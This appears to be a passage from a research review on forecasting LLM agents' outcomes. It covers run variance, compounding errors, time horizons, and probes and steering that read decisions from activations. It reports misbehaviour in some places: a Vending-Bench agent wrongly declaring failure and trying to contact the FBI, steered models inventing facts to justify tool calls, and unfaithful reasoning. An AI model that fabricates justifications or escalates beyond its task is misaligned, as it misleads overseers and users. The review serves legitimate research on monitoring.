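| GLM-5, Web-Bench | 24% | 13% | 0.65 | 87–93% |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34% | 15–20% | 0.56–0.67 | 80–91% |
| MiniMax M2.7, Web-Bench | 17% | 12% | 0.60 | 88–94% |
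| Qwen3.6-27B, full history | 76% | 16% | 0.56 | 84–91% |

MiniMax M2.7's results changed on fewer tasks than Qwen3.6-27B's, but the two models have similar correlations. MiniMax looks steadier mainly because it fails so often. In every row, differences between tasks account for more than half the variation, so learning which tasks an agent can do would remove more of a forecaster's uncertainty than chance would leave.

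The table is a poor guide to agents in general. Five of the six agents wrote software for tasks with automated tests, and only one of the six used a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The Qwen3.6-27B row is based on just 50 tasks, and the two Web-Bench rows have the problems caused by that benchmark's skipping rule.

### Did the model vary, or its surroundings?

An agent's environment can change between runs even if the model does the same thing. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) removes this source of variation by using ten simulated tools that always return the same result for the same call, so any remaining variation across its 19 tasks comes from the model. It builds on earlier work with agents that answered questions by looking up information. Those agents averaged between 2.0 and 4.2 different sequences of actions in ten runs, and they were more likely to fail when they were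 less consistent. Runs with so few different action sequences are far easier to forecast than runs whose text diverges almost immediately.

The WatchPoint paper attributes the flips on Web-Bench to the environment, and its logs show several possible causes. If the agent contacted a web server that was still starting, it got an error and began to fix a problem that didn't exist in the other run. A command could hit its 60-second limit in one run and finish in time in the other. The computer also listed files in a different order from run to run, so the agent sometimes edited a different file first.

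The temperature was zero, so Yang and colleagues are right that the flips didn't come from sampling itself. But they reached both models through commercial services, where rounding can still change a greedy reply. They didn't rerun the agents with the environment or the arithmetic held fixed, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

A busy server can affect an agent in a much cruder way than rounding. Su and colleagues gave their agent the same 50 tasks while increasing the number of tasks the server handled at once. All runs used temperature zero and kept the full history.

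| Tasks running at once | Solved out of 50 | Median time per task (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 38 | 10 |
| 16 | 31 | 26 |
| 32 | 20 | 70 |
| 48 | 7 | 90 |

The server ran short of memory, so requests had to wait. If a request produced no token for ten minutes, the task ended. A forecaster who knew how often the agent solved each task on a quiet server would have greatly overestimated its success rate on a busy one. Batch-invariant software wouldn't have helped, because the agent failed for lack of time.

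Resetting the environment before each run removes some of these differences. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office tasks across several web applications, such as recording a staff grievance and its follow-up. It restored every application to the same state before each run and gave partial scores between 0 and 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000, 0.214 and 0.679 in three runs of the grievance task. It passed none of the test's checks in the first run, and in the last it completed everything in two of the three applications.

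On another task, reimbursing an employee's expenses, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 in three runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 all three times, so its runs gave no reason to expect a different score.

Shi and colleagues chose these tasks to illustrate how much runs can vary, so the tasks aren't typical. Across the whole test, the best of three attempts scored about eight points higher than a single attempt. It was much easier to forecast whether an agent would complete an entire task than to forecast its partial score, because no model completed more than 4% of the tasks. A forecast of failure would have been right at least 96% of the time.

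They argue that the environment can't explain the variation because every run began from the same state. But the reset fixes only the start. After that, a page may load more slowly or an application may finish background work later than in another run, and the agent then sees a different screen. Their more convincing explanation is that the agent makes different choices along the way, such as which application to open first or whether to retry a failed action. An agent that spends 50 steps on an unfamiliar form may not have enough left for the rest of the task.

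The program around a model can also cause different endings. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent that uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to test the screens and menus of in-car entertainment systems. The agent ran each of six tests five times, and 25 of the 30 runs gave the most common result for their test. Whenever two runs of a test both reached a verdict on whether the feature worked, the verdicts matched. Results differed because some runs used up their permitted steps or retries and ended in an error.

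Even reading a finished run in full may not reveal whether it will be scored as a success, because a language model judge can score the same run differently each time. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, uses such a judge. Three complete repeats, each with a fresh agent, environment and simulated user, gave success rates with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi 2.6. When the judge scored one fixed set of runs three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79 points. Three repeats are too few to tell which source of variation is larger.

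## Do errors compound over a long run, and does that make its outcome harder to forecast?

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong. Suppose each step succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent then completes $n$ steps with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = q^n .$$

If errors are independent and any one of them fails the task, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right completes it 90% of the time. Errors compound in this model, but a longer task doesn't always have a less predictable result.

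### The path and the outcome

The table assumes that an agent gets 99% of its steps right and that a perfect forecaster who has seen the run so far could correctly predict its next action 90% of the time.

| Steps | Chance of success | Best accuracy, success or failure | Best accuracy, full list of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 35% |
| 69 | 50% | 50% | 0.07% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% | 0.003% |
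| 200 | 13% | 87% | under 0.001% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 99.3% | under 0.001% |

The path gets steadily harder to forecast, because every step adds uncertainty that no later step removes. The outcome is hardest to forecast at 69 steps, where success and failure are equally likely and the floor of $p(1-p)$ is highest. Beyond that, the outcome gets easier to forecast because failure is increasingly likely.

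Even then, the forecaster can't predict at which step the run will fail. The first mistake comes at step 100 on average, but the standard deviation is almost 100 steps, and the chance that it comes at any particular step is at most 1%.

A more reliable agent isn't always easier to forecast. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% moves the point at which a run is equally likely to succeed or fail from 69 steps to 693. The chance of completing a 500-step task rises from 0.7% to 61%, so a forecaster can be almost certain that the weaker agent will fail but will often be wrong about the better one.

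### Are language models doomed to drift?

In slides for a March 2023 debate at New York University, the AI researcher Yann LeCun used this model to argue that autoregressive language models, which generate each token from the ones before it, are doomed. If each token has a probability $e$ of permanently straying from the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which falls towards zero as the answer gets longer.

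*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) accepts the algebra but questions its two assumptions, that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) points out that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. With one fatal error per thousand tokens, a 10,000-token answer would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. Reasoning models do much better than that, so their fatal errors must be far rarer, or most of their errors must not be fatal.

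The same formula can support a more hopeful conclusion. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps that a model can complete with probability $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln q} .$$

When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps that a model can complete half the time. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% increases that number from 69 to 138, although the gain on a single-step test is only half a percentage point.

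Success rates multiply in some tests. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) cites a benchmark, MATH², whose problems each combine several mathematical skills. Models' success rate on these problems was roughly the product of their success rates on the separate skills, so two skills at 80% each would give 64%.

### Half-lives and time horizons

METR, a research non-profit, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can do. It times skilled people on each task, mostly in software, and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the time people took. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Its 80% horizon is defined the same way and is shorter.

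Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need. Survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail, calls this chance the hazard rate. A constant hazard gives

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

where $S(t)$ is the success rate on tasks of length $t$ and $h$ is the 50% horizon, which acts as the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two.

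This model predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. *BRIDGE* (2026) found horizons of 40 minutes and two hours for the leading models on other benchmarks, a ratio of about a third. It estimated how long the tasks take humans from the models' performance.

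Ord took the good fit as a sign that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. Human success rates fell more slowly with task length. People succeeded at about half of 1.5-hour tasks. A constant hazard would then predict 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. What changed his mind was a re-analysis of METR's data with the Weibull curve,

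$$S(t) = e^{-(t/c)^k},$$

where $c$ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if $k = 1$, falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. The estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model, clustering around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

Estimates of the horizon at high success rates depend heavily on the choice of curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, though METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. If the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, a constant hazard would give an 80% horizon of about five hours and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. With $k = 0.6$, these would be about two and a half hours and 50 seconds. According to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's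 own type of curve does, although both fit the data about equally well.

### What an average of 50% hides

An agent that solves 50% of two-hour tasks might have an even chance on each one, or it might always solve half of them and never solve the others. Both would be at the same point on METR's curve, but a forecaster could be sure of the result on a particular task only with the second kind of agent.

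Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, make this explicit by defining the horizon as an average over tasks that each have their own probability of success. They reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the time people take.

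When METR runs an agent several times on the same task, the runs usually all succeed or all fail. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a figure from Nguyen and Fithian that this happened in 83% of sets of runs, compared with about 60% predicted if the runs were independent. The most likely explanation is that tasks of similar length differ widely in how hard they are for a given agent.

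Such a mixture can also make the hazard appear to fall when it doesn't. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and four hours on the rest. It succeeds on 67% of one-hour tasks. If the hazard were constant and the same for every task, that rate would imply 4% success on eight-hour tasks, but the agent actually succeeds on 13%, nearly all from the easier group. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that METR can't establish from such a curve alone that the hazard falls within a task, however precisely it measures the curve.

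Repeated runs give more information. If a task has a constant hazard $\lambda$, two runs of length $t$ both succeed with probability $e^{-\lambda t} \times e^{-\lambda t} = e^{-2\lambda t}$, the same as for a single run of length $2t$. This equality survives averaging over tasks with different hazards, as long as the mix of hazards is the same at every length. With a Weibull hazard inside each task,

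$$P(\text{both runs succeed at } t) = S\left(2^{1/k}\,t\right),$$

so a rising hazard makes the multiplier smaller than two. In Zhao's estimates, the multiplier for a typical frontier model was 1.3 in METR's older data and 1.4 in the newer data, which would mean that the hazard rises.

That is the opposite of what the curves seemed to show, but the evidence isn't firm. When Zhao used only the newer tasks that people had been timed completing, the estimates for the frontier models no longer ruled out a constant hazard. The method also assumes that a two-hour task resembles the first two hours of a longer one. A multiplier below two could simply mean that difficulty grows faster than the time people take.

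For a forecaster, the agreement between runs matters more than the shape of the hazard. Zhao's typical estimate for the newer data and his illustrative curve steepness imply that two runs would both succeed on about 43% of tasks at the 50% horizon and both fail on another 43%. Someone who knew the agent's success rate on each task could then predict a run's outcome correctly 86% to 92% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who knew only how long the tasks take people.

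### Mistakes that agents repair and mistakes they repeat

Recovery changes the arithmetic completely. Suppose an agent goes off track on 1% of steps, but each step spent off track has a 20% chance of putting it right. In the long run it is on track

$$\frac{0.20}{0.01 + 0.20} \approx 95\%$$

of the time, however long the task is. Without recovery, its chance of getting through 1,000 steps would be 0.004%. If one mistake in ten is beyond repair, only those compound, at 0.1% per step, and the agent avoids them all for 100 steps 90% of the time.

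Agents do repair mistakes when the task shows them what went wrong. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) tested agents that work through a computer's command line. Successful runs took 20 to 33 rounds of trial and adjustment on three of the tasks: cracking the password of a compressed archive, fixing a conflict between software packages, and exploring a maze without seeing it. Hardly any run could have succeeded this way if a single error had been fatal.

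Sinha and colleagues designed a task with no such feedback to test how well models carry out a plan they already have. The prompt gives a model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn gives the model a word, and it has to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning.

Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point.

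Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy fell as the runs went on because the text had grown too long for the model to handle, or because the model's earlier mistakes led it to make more. They replaced the model's past answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with an error-free history, and it fell further with each increase in the share of errors. They call the effect of these earlier errors self-conditioning.

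Larger models lost less accuracy over long runs, but their size did not protect them from the effect of earlier errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but became less accurate as it contained more errors. This is probably because models learn to continue text in the way it has been going, so a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

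Self-conditioning can't explain why more than half of Qwen3-32B's runs had gone wrong by turn 15, because the first mistake in a run always follows a history without mistakes. It matters on tasks where an agent can make some mistakes and still succeed, because it makes errors cluster in some runs while others stay free of them. An early error on such a task therefore helps a forecaster, since more errors are likely to follow.

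Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded correct results, or because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the context. Removing old turns also helped models that didn't reason. Asking models to check their previous answers gave mixed results, because the checking used up context and sometimes introduced new mistakes.

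Reasoning also lengthened the task that a model could do in one go. When the prompt listed all the words at once, the most numbers a model could add with at least 80% accuracy was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the simple model, GPT-5's result corresponds to one mistake in about 9,800 steps.

Adding numbers from a list is far simpler than an agent's usual work. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They warn that it is hard to tell objectively which steps in such runs were mistakes.

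### When a few steps decide the result

Steps also differ in how much depends on them. Suppose a 100-step task begins with three difficult choices, each of which the agent gets right 80% of the time, followed by 97 routine steps that it gets right 99.99% of the time. Its chance of success is 51%. An agent that gets every step right 99.3% of the time has about the same chance, so the two outcomes are about equally hard to forecast from the prompt.

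The forecasts for the two agents differ once the run is under way. A forecaster who sees that the first agent has made all three choices correctly can be 99% sure of success with almost the whole run still to come. The second agent's chance of success is still only 71% after 50 steps without an error. The agent runs described earlier look more like the first agent, because their decisive step typically came about a quarter of the way through, but a forecaster can use this only if they can recognise a right choice when it is made.

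### Do longer runs fail less consistently?

An agent can fail the same way every time or differently on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by splitting a model's error into bias, the part that is the same on every attempt, and variance, the part that changes. For a test that the model passes with probability $p$, the squared-error version of the split is

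$$\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{error}} \;=\; \underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} \;+\; \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}} .$$

The variance is the same $p(1-p)$ that sets the lowest possible Brier score. Hägele and colleagues focus on its share of the total error, which they call error-incoherence. They used the Brier version for the automated tests in SWE-bench coding tasks and a log-loss version for multiple-choice questions. They tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 samples per question.

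The variance share was higher on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had a clearly higher variance share than the shorter half, though their accuracy was similar.

Larger models weren't consistently steadier. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, the share of error due to variance fell with size on easy questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend was noisy. This share also rose with size in small networks trained to imitate the steps of an optimisation program, because bias fell faster than variance.

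Hägele and colleagues predict from this that when advanced AI systems fail on complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The experiments are weak evidence for that prediction, because nearly all the tasks had a known right answer, and Hägele and colleagues don't believe that training had rewarded the wrong goal on any of them. They accept that bias could come to dominate on tasks where training had rewarded the wrong goal.

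The link with length may not be causal either, since uncertainty about an answer may make a model reason for longer. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so longer reasoning doesn't seem to cause inconsistency by itself. On the multiple-choice tests, each sample also had different worked examples in its prompt, which may account for some of the measured variance.

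The variance share also doesn't measure how unpredictable a model is. In the formula above, it equals $p$ for a single test, so it is 95% for a model that passes 95% of the time and 5% for one that passes 5% of the time. Yet a forecaster can be right about either model 95% of the time.

Averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to their number, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini. But an agent that has already sent an email or spent money can't average that step over several attempts.

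### Running a vending machine for months

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested how long agents can keep a simple business going. The agent starts with \$500 and pays \$2 a day to operate a simulated vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the cash. Most models had five runs, each lasting up to 2,000 messages and using about 25 million tokens. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold stock.

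| Model | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | \$2,218 | \$476 |
| o3-mini | \$907 | \$369 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | \$594 | \$439 |
| GPT-4o mini | \$582 | \$421 |
| GPT-4o | \$335 | \$266 |

A person who tried the task once, for five hours, finished with \$844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average was much higher, but only three of its five runs made money. Those three must have averaged at least \$3,370 to produce the overall average, which was therefore a poor guide to any single run.

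In its best run, Claude tracked the sales of each product and found that weekends were busier. In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, it treated an order as delivered before the goods had arrived, and then couldn't stock the machine. It wrongly concluded that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI.

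All the models had runs that went off course like this, and they rarely recovered. The breakdowns showed no clear link to when the model's context filled up, so Backlund and Petersson doubt that memory limits caused them. LeCun's argument depends on errors that an agent can't undo, and these breakdowns come close to that. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, though, and newer ones may go off course less often. According to *AutoVend* (2026), Vending-Bench 2 extends the test to a full simulated year, and an Arena version has several agents compete.

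An agent's final net worth is harder to forecast than whether it succeeds or fails on a long task. A forecaster may be almost certain that the agent will derail at some point in the year, and can therefore predict failure. But how much money it ends up with depends on when it derails, which could be in the first month or the eleventh.

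## How early can a decision be read from a model's internal states?

A forecaster with access to a model's activations can see everything the network has computed so far. The activations determine the probabilities of the next token but not the random draw that selects it, so even a perfect reader can learn only how likely the decision is from that point on.

### What the activations leave open

Let $M_t$ be the probability that a run will end in a given decision, such as a refusal, once the model has written $t$ tokens. As before the first token, the activations add nothing in principle to what the text and the weights already imply. The accuracy ceiling for this prefix is

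$$\max(M_t,\; 1-M_t).$$

Some text generators hold information that their output doesn't reveal. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) analyses samplers that pass a hidden state from one block of text to the next. Someone who could read that state might forecast better than someone who saw only the text, much as someone who could see a reasoning model's working might forecast better than a customer who can't. But the hidden state can't reveal later draws, because the samplers use fresh random numbers for every block.

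An actual probe usually falls short of $M_t$ because it typically reads one layer at one token, and a small classifier can pick up only simple patterns.

### How a run uses up its uncertainty

The probability of the decision now is the average of what it will be after the next token:

$$M_t \;=\; \sum_w P(w \mid \text{prefix})\, M_{t+1}(w),$$

where $M_{t+1}(w)$ is the probability of the decision if the next token is $w$. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, use this rule to track how likely each answer is at every point in a response. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The probability can move a long way, but nobody can know in advance whether it will rise or fall. If a perfect forecaster expected it to average 80% a sentence later, it would already be 80%.

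The law of total variance splits the uncertainty that remains at any point into the part that the next token resolves and the part that it leaves:

$$M_t(1-M_t) \;=\; \operatorname{Var}(M_{t+1}) \;+\; \mathbb{E}\left[M_{t+1}(1-M_{t+1})\right].$$

At the end of the run the probability is 0 or 1, so no uncertainty is left. The forecaster's initial uncertainty, $p(1-p)$, therefore equals the sum of the average amounts of uncertainty resolved at each token.

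Suppose a model refuses a request in 60% of runs, and its first four tokens are always the same. The fifth token is "harmful" in 60% of runs, and the model refuses in 98% of those. It is "academic" in the other 40%, and the model refuses in 3% of those.

| Point in the run | Chance of refusal | Best accuracy, on average | Lowest Brier score, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first token | 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
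| After four tokens | 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| After five tokens | 98% or 3% | 97.6% | 0.023 |
| At the end | 100% or 0% | 100% | 0 |

A probe at the fourth token might detect the upcoming fork and even read the probability of each word, but its best forecast is still a refusal, which is right 60% of the time. One token later, a forecaster could be right 97.6% of the time just by checking for the word "harmful".

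For a fork between two tokens with probabilities $w$ and $1-w$, which lead to the decision with probabilities $a$ and $b$, the amount of uncertainty resolved is

$$w(1-w)(a-b)^2 .$$

In the example this is 0.217, 90% of the original 0.24. A token resolves much of the uncertainty about the decision only if its draw is uncertain and the decision depends on it. Another model might also refuse 60% of the time but reach its decision through hundreds of draws that each have a small effect, and the best forecaster's accuracy would then rise slowly.

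### Tool calls before the first word of reasoning

*Therefore I am. I Think* tested how well a probe can predict, before a model starts to reason, whether the model will call a tool. It mainly used two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The first of two benchmarks, When2Call, pairs requests with a list of available tools. The right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or say that the request can't be met. The second combines two parts of BFCL, one with requests that the available tools can handle and one with requests they can't.

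The researchers trained linear probes to predict, from the activations just before the first reasoning token, whether the model would call a tool. They evaluated the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with a tool call than to one without. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best probes exceeded 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and 0.90 in the fourth.

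Scores dropped at about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then recovered to nearly 1 by the end. The dip must come from information these probes missed by reading a single token. The best possible score can't fall as a run goes on, because a later forecaster still has all the earlier text and activations. The paper suggests that reasoning may introduce uncertainty, which could be true of some individual decisions but wouldn't explain the drop in scores.

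The probes' target was the action in the model's recorded trace, and the paper doesn't describe running the same prompt repeatedly to find out how often the action varied. A high AUROC doesn't settle that. Suppose a share $c$ of the decisions are coin flips and the rest are certain, half of them tool calls and half not. A perfect forecaster would then have

$$\text{AUROC} = 1-\frac{c^2}{2}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = 1-\frac{c}{2}.$$

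If 32% of the decisions were coin flips, a perfect forecaster would have an AUROC of 0.95 and be right 84% of the time. An imperfect probe could get the same AUROC on decisions that were all certain.

### What steering adds

The researchers also tried to change the decisions. They took the average difference between the activations that preceded tool calls and those that didn't, and added or subtracted a multiple of it while the model ran. The table shows how many decisions changed at the strongest setting with reasoning on, out of 100 held-out examples for each direction.

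| Model | Benchmark | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the overall range as 7% to 79%. As a control, the researchers steered with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task, and no decisions changed. If a third of the decisions had been 50/50, about one in six should have changed each time the model wrote new reasoning. The control therefore suggests that most of the tested decisions were nearly certain, although repeated runs without steering would test this more directly.

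Steering shows that this direction in the activations can influence the choice. But the researchers kept steering while the model wrote, so the result doesn't show that the model had made the choice before reasoning. Steering Qwen3-4B to call a tool worked on 62% of When2Call examples with reasoning on and 29% with reasoning off, which is consistent with an effect that builds up as the model reasons.

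The reasoning often justified the altered decision. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool controlled the volume, Qwen3-4B normally replied that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it gave reasons for setting the volume to 100 and then did so. Two language models classified how the steered responses differed from the originals, and they gave the same classification for 58 of the tool calls induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of these, they judged that Qwen3-4B had invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call. A forecaster who reads the reasoning could therefore find a persuasive argument that didn't cause the decision, at least when someone has altered the activations.

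### Probes that may decline to answer

In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B explain its reasoning before answering multiple-choice questions. They trained probes to predict the eventual answer from the activations at the last token of the prompt, and let the probes decline to forecast. The probes predicted better than chance on all eight sets of questions. Their accuracy reached 88% on the science questions of ARC but was much lower on some other sets.

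Ashok and May then used a separate set of examples to find the confidence level above which a probe was right at least 90% of the time. When a probe's confidence was below that level, the model wrote its explanation as usual. The probes were confident enough to answer an average of 37% of the questions. Across 27 datasets, which also covered tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review, stopping early reduced computation by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 points.

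The same approach can predict whether a model will refuse or decline to answer. The probes gave a forecast in 83% of cases on WildJailbreak, a set of harmful and harmless requests, and in just over 15% on KnownUnknown, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. When they gave a forecast, they were right more than 90% of the time on both datasets. Probes worked better on larger models and somewhat worse when the output was long.

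When a probe doesn't give a forecast, the decision may still be open, or the probe may just be unable to detect it. One of Ashok and May's findings weakly supports the first explanation. The questions on which their probes predicted the wrong answer tended to be ones that the model itself got wrong, and models may well answer such questions less consistently, though only repeated runs could confirm that.

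### The final answer or the next name?

When a model compares several candidates, it writes their names. Just before it writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to produce that name. A probe trained to find the final answer could be detecting the name about to be written rather than the model's decision.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested for this by training two probes on the same activations, one to predict the next candidate the model would mention and the other to predict its final answer. They used DecisionDepth, a set of artificial logic puzzles with several symmetrical candidates, and looked at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, provided it hadn't yet named the right one.

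| Model | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. For Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

Han and colleagues also replaced the activations just before one candidate's name with those from just before another's. The model then wrote the second name 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without replacement. They describe this experiment as exploratory. Its results fit the idea that the activations at these points determine which name the model writes next but not its final answer.

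The final answers were nearly certain before Qwen3.5-4B wrote anything, even though the probe did no better than chance at that point. The model solved 98.7% of the puzzles, so a forecaster who worked out each solution and predicted that the model would reach it would have been right that often. The probe may have failed because the network hadn't computed the answer yet, just as the result of a long division is fixed from the start but appears nowhere until someone works it out. A low probe score is therefore poor evidence that a decision is hard to forecast.

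Han and colleagues also report a counterexample to their main result. Qwen3-8B answered general-knowledge questions from MMLU with reasoning on, and the probes could use all the text so far instead of a single token. The probe for the final answer beat the best constant guess by 63 percentage points, and the probe for the next mention beat it by 23. Even before the model had referred to any option, the final-answer probe beat the constant guess by 40 points. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, this probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 11% of the time, so it was predicting the model's choice rather than working out the correct answer.

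The two experiments used different models, tasks, positions and types of probe, so nobody can say which difference reversed the result. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors, but some of their probes failed to train on the puzzles.

A probe can also read information that the model doesn't use, so a forecast that assumes the model will use it can be wrong. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B a task that requires keeping track of nested brackets. A probe identified the number of open brackets with 82% accuracy, but the model got every answer wrong.

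### Finding the fork by resampling

Resampling measures $M_t$ without a probe. The researcher cuts off a response at some point, has the model continue it many times, and counts how often it makes each decision.

Bigelow and colleagues tried up to ten alternative tokens at every position in responses from GPT-3.5, using only those that had a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations from each. This took about a million tokens per response, so they analysed only 30 examples from each of seven tasks.

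One question required the model to identify an American actress from her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely one until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia". From then on, it was almost certain to answer Mia Sara. The probability of that answer was about 40% at the first token and nearly 100% at the last, so the model's confidence at the end was no guide to how uncertain the outcome had been at the start.

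The outcome of a physics question stayed open much longer, until the model wrote the first digit of its result, which was 9 with a probability of 54% and 8 with 29%. In a mathematics problem, one of the forks was at a token few forecasters would think to watch, an opening bracket that introduced an unnecessary remark.

The likely answer changed abruptly at least once in 63% of responses on a task about joining the last letters of names, 43% on MMLU, 27% on the GSM8K mathematics problems and none on a simple task about tracking coin flips. The actress example followed a greedily decoded response, whose probabilities needn't behave like a martingale. It therefore shows that a fork exists, but not how a typical sampled run would reach its answer.

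Working with whole sentences takes less computation. *Thought Anchors* (2025) found that in two reasoning models, sentences that planned or dealt with uncertainty affected the final answer more than sentences that calculated or recalled facts. *Thought Branches* (2025) measures a sentence's importance by having the model write something different in its place and continue from there. Reasoning models often return to an idea after it is removed, so the method also counts how many interventions it takes to keep the idea out.

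A sentence that is important in this sense may barely improve a forecast. Suppose the model writes a certain plan in 99% of runs, and the plan raises the chance of a correct answer from 5% to 95%. Learning whether the plan appears then reduces the variance of the outcome (correct or incorrect) by an average of only $0.99 \times 0.01 \times 0.9^2 \approx 0.008$, because the forecaster already expected the plan.

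### Training probes on the probabilities themselves

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, combined the two methods. They resampled ten responses by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to mathematics questions and trained linear probes to predict the resulting distribution of answers at each token, rather than the single answer the model gave. They scored the probes by KL divergence, which measures how far a forecast distribution is from the true one. It suits this purpose because it equals the forecast's expected log loss minus the lowest possible expected log loss.

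The probes' average divergence was 0.11 when they used Llama's own activations and 0.19 when they used activations from another model, Gemma-2-2B, as it read the same text. Always predicting the most common answer gave 0.85. Most of the information the probes needed was therefore available to any model that could follow the reasoning, and a smaller part was easier to read from Llama itself. These figures probably overstate the probes' accuracy, because Zur and colleagues tested them on held-out tokens from the same responses, and the distribution of answers often barely changes from one token to the next.

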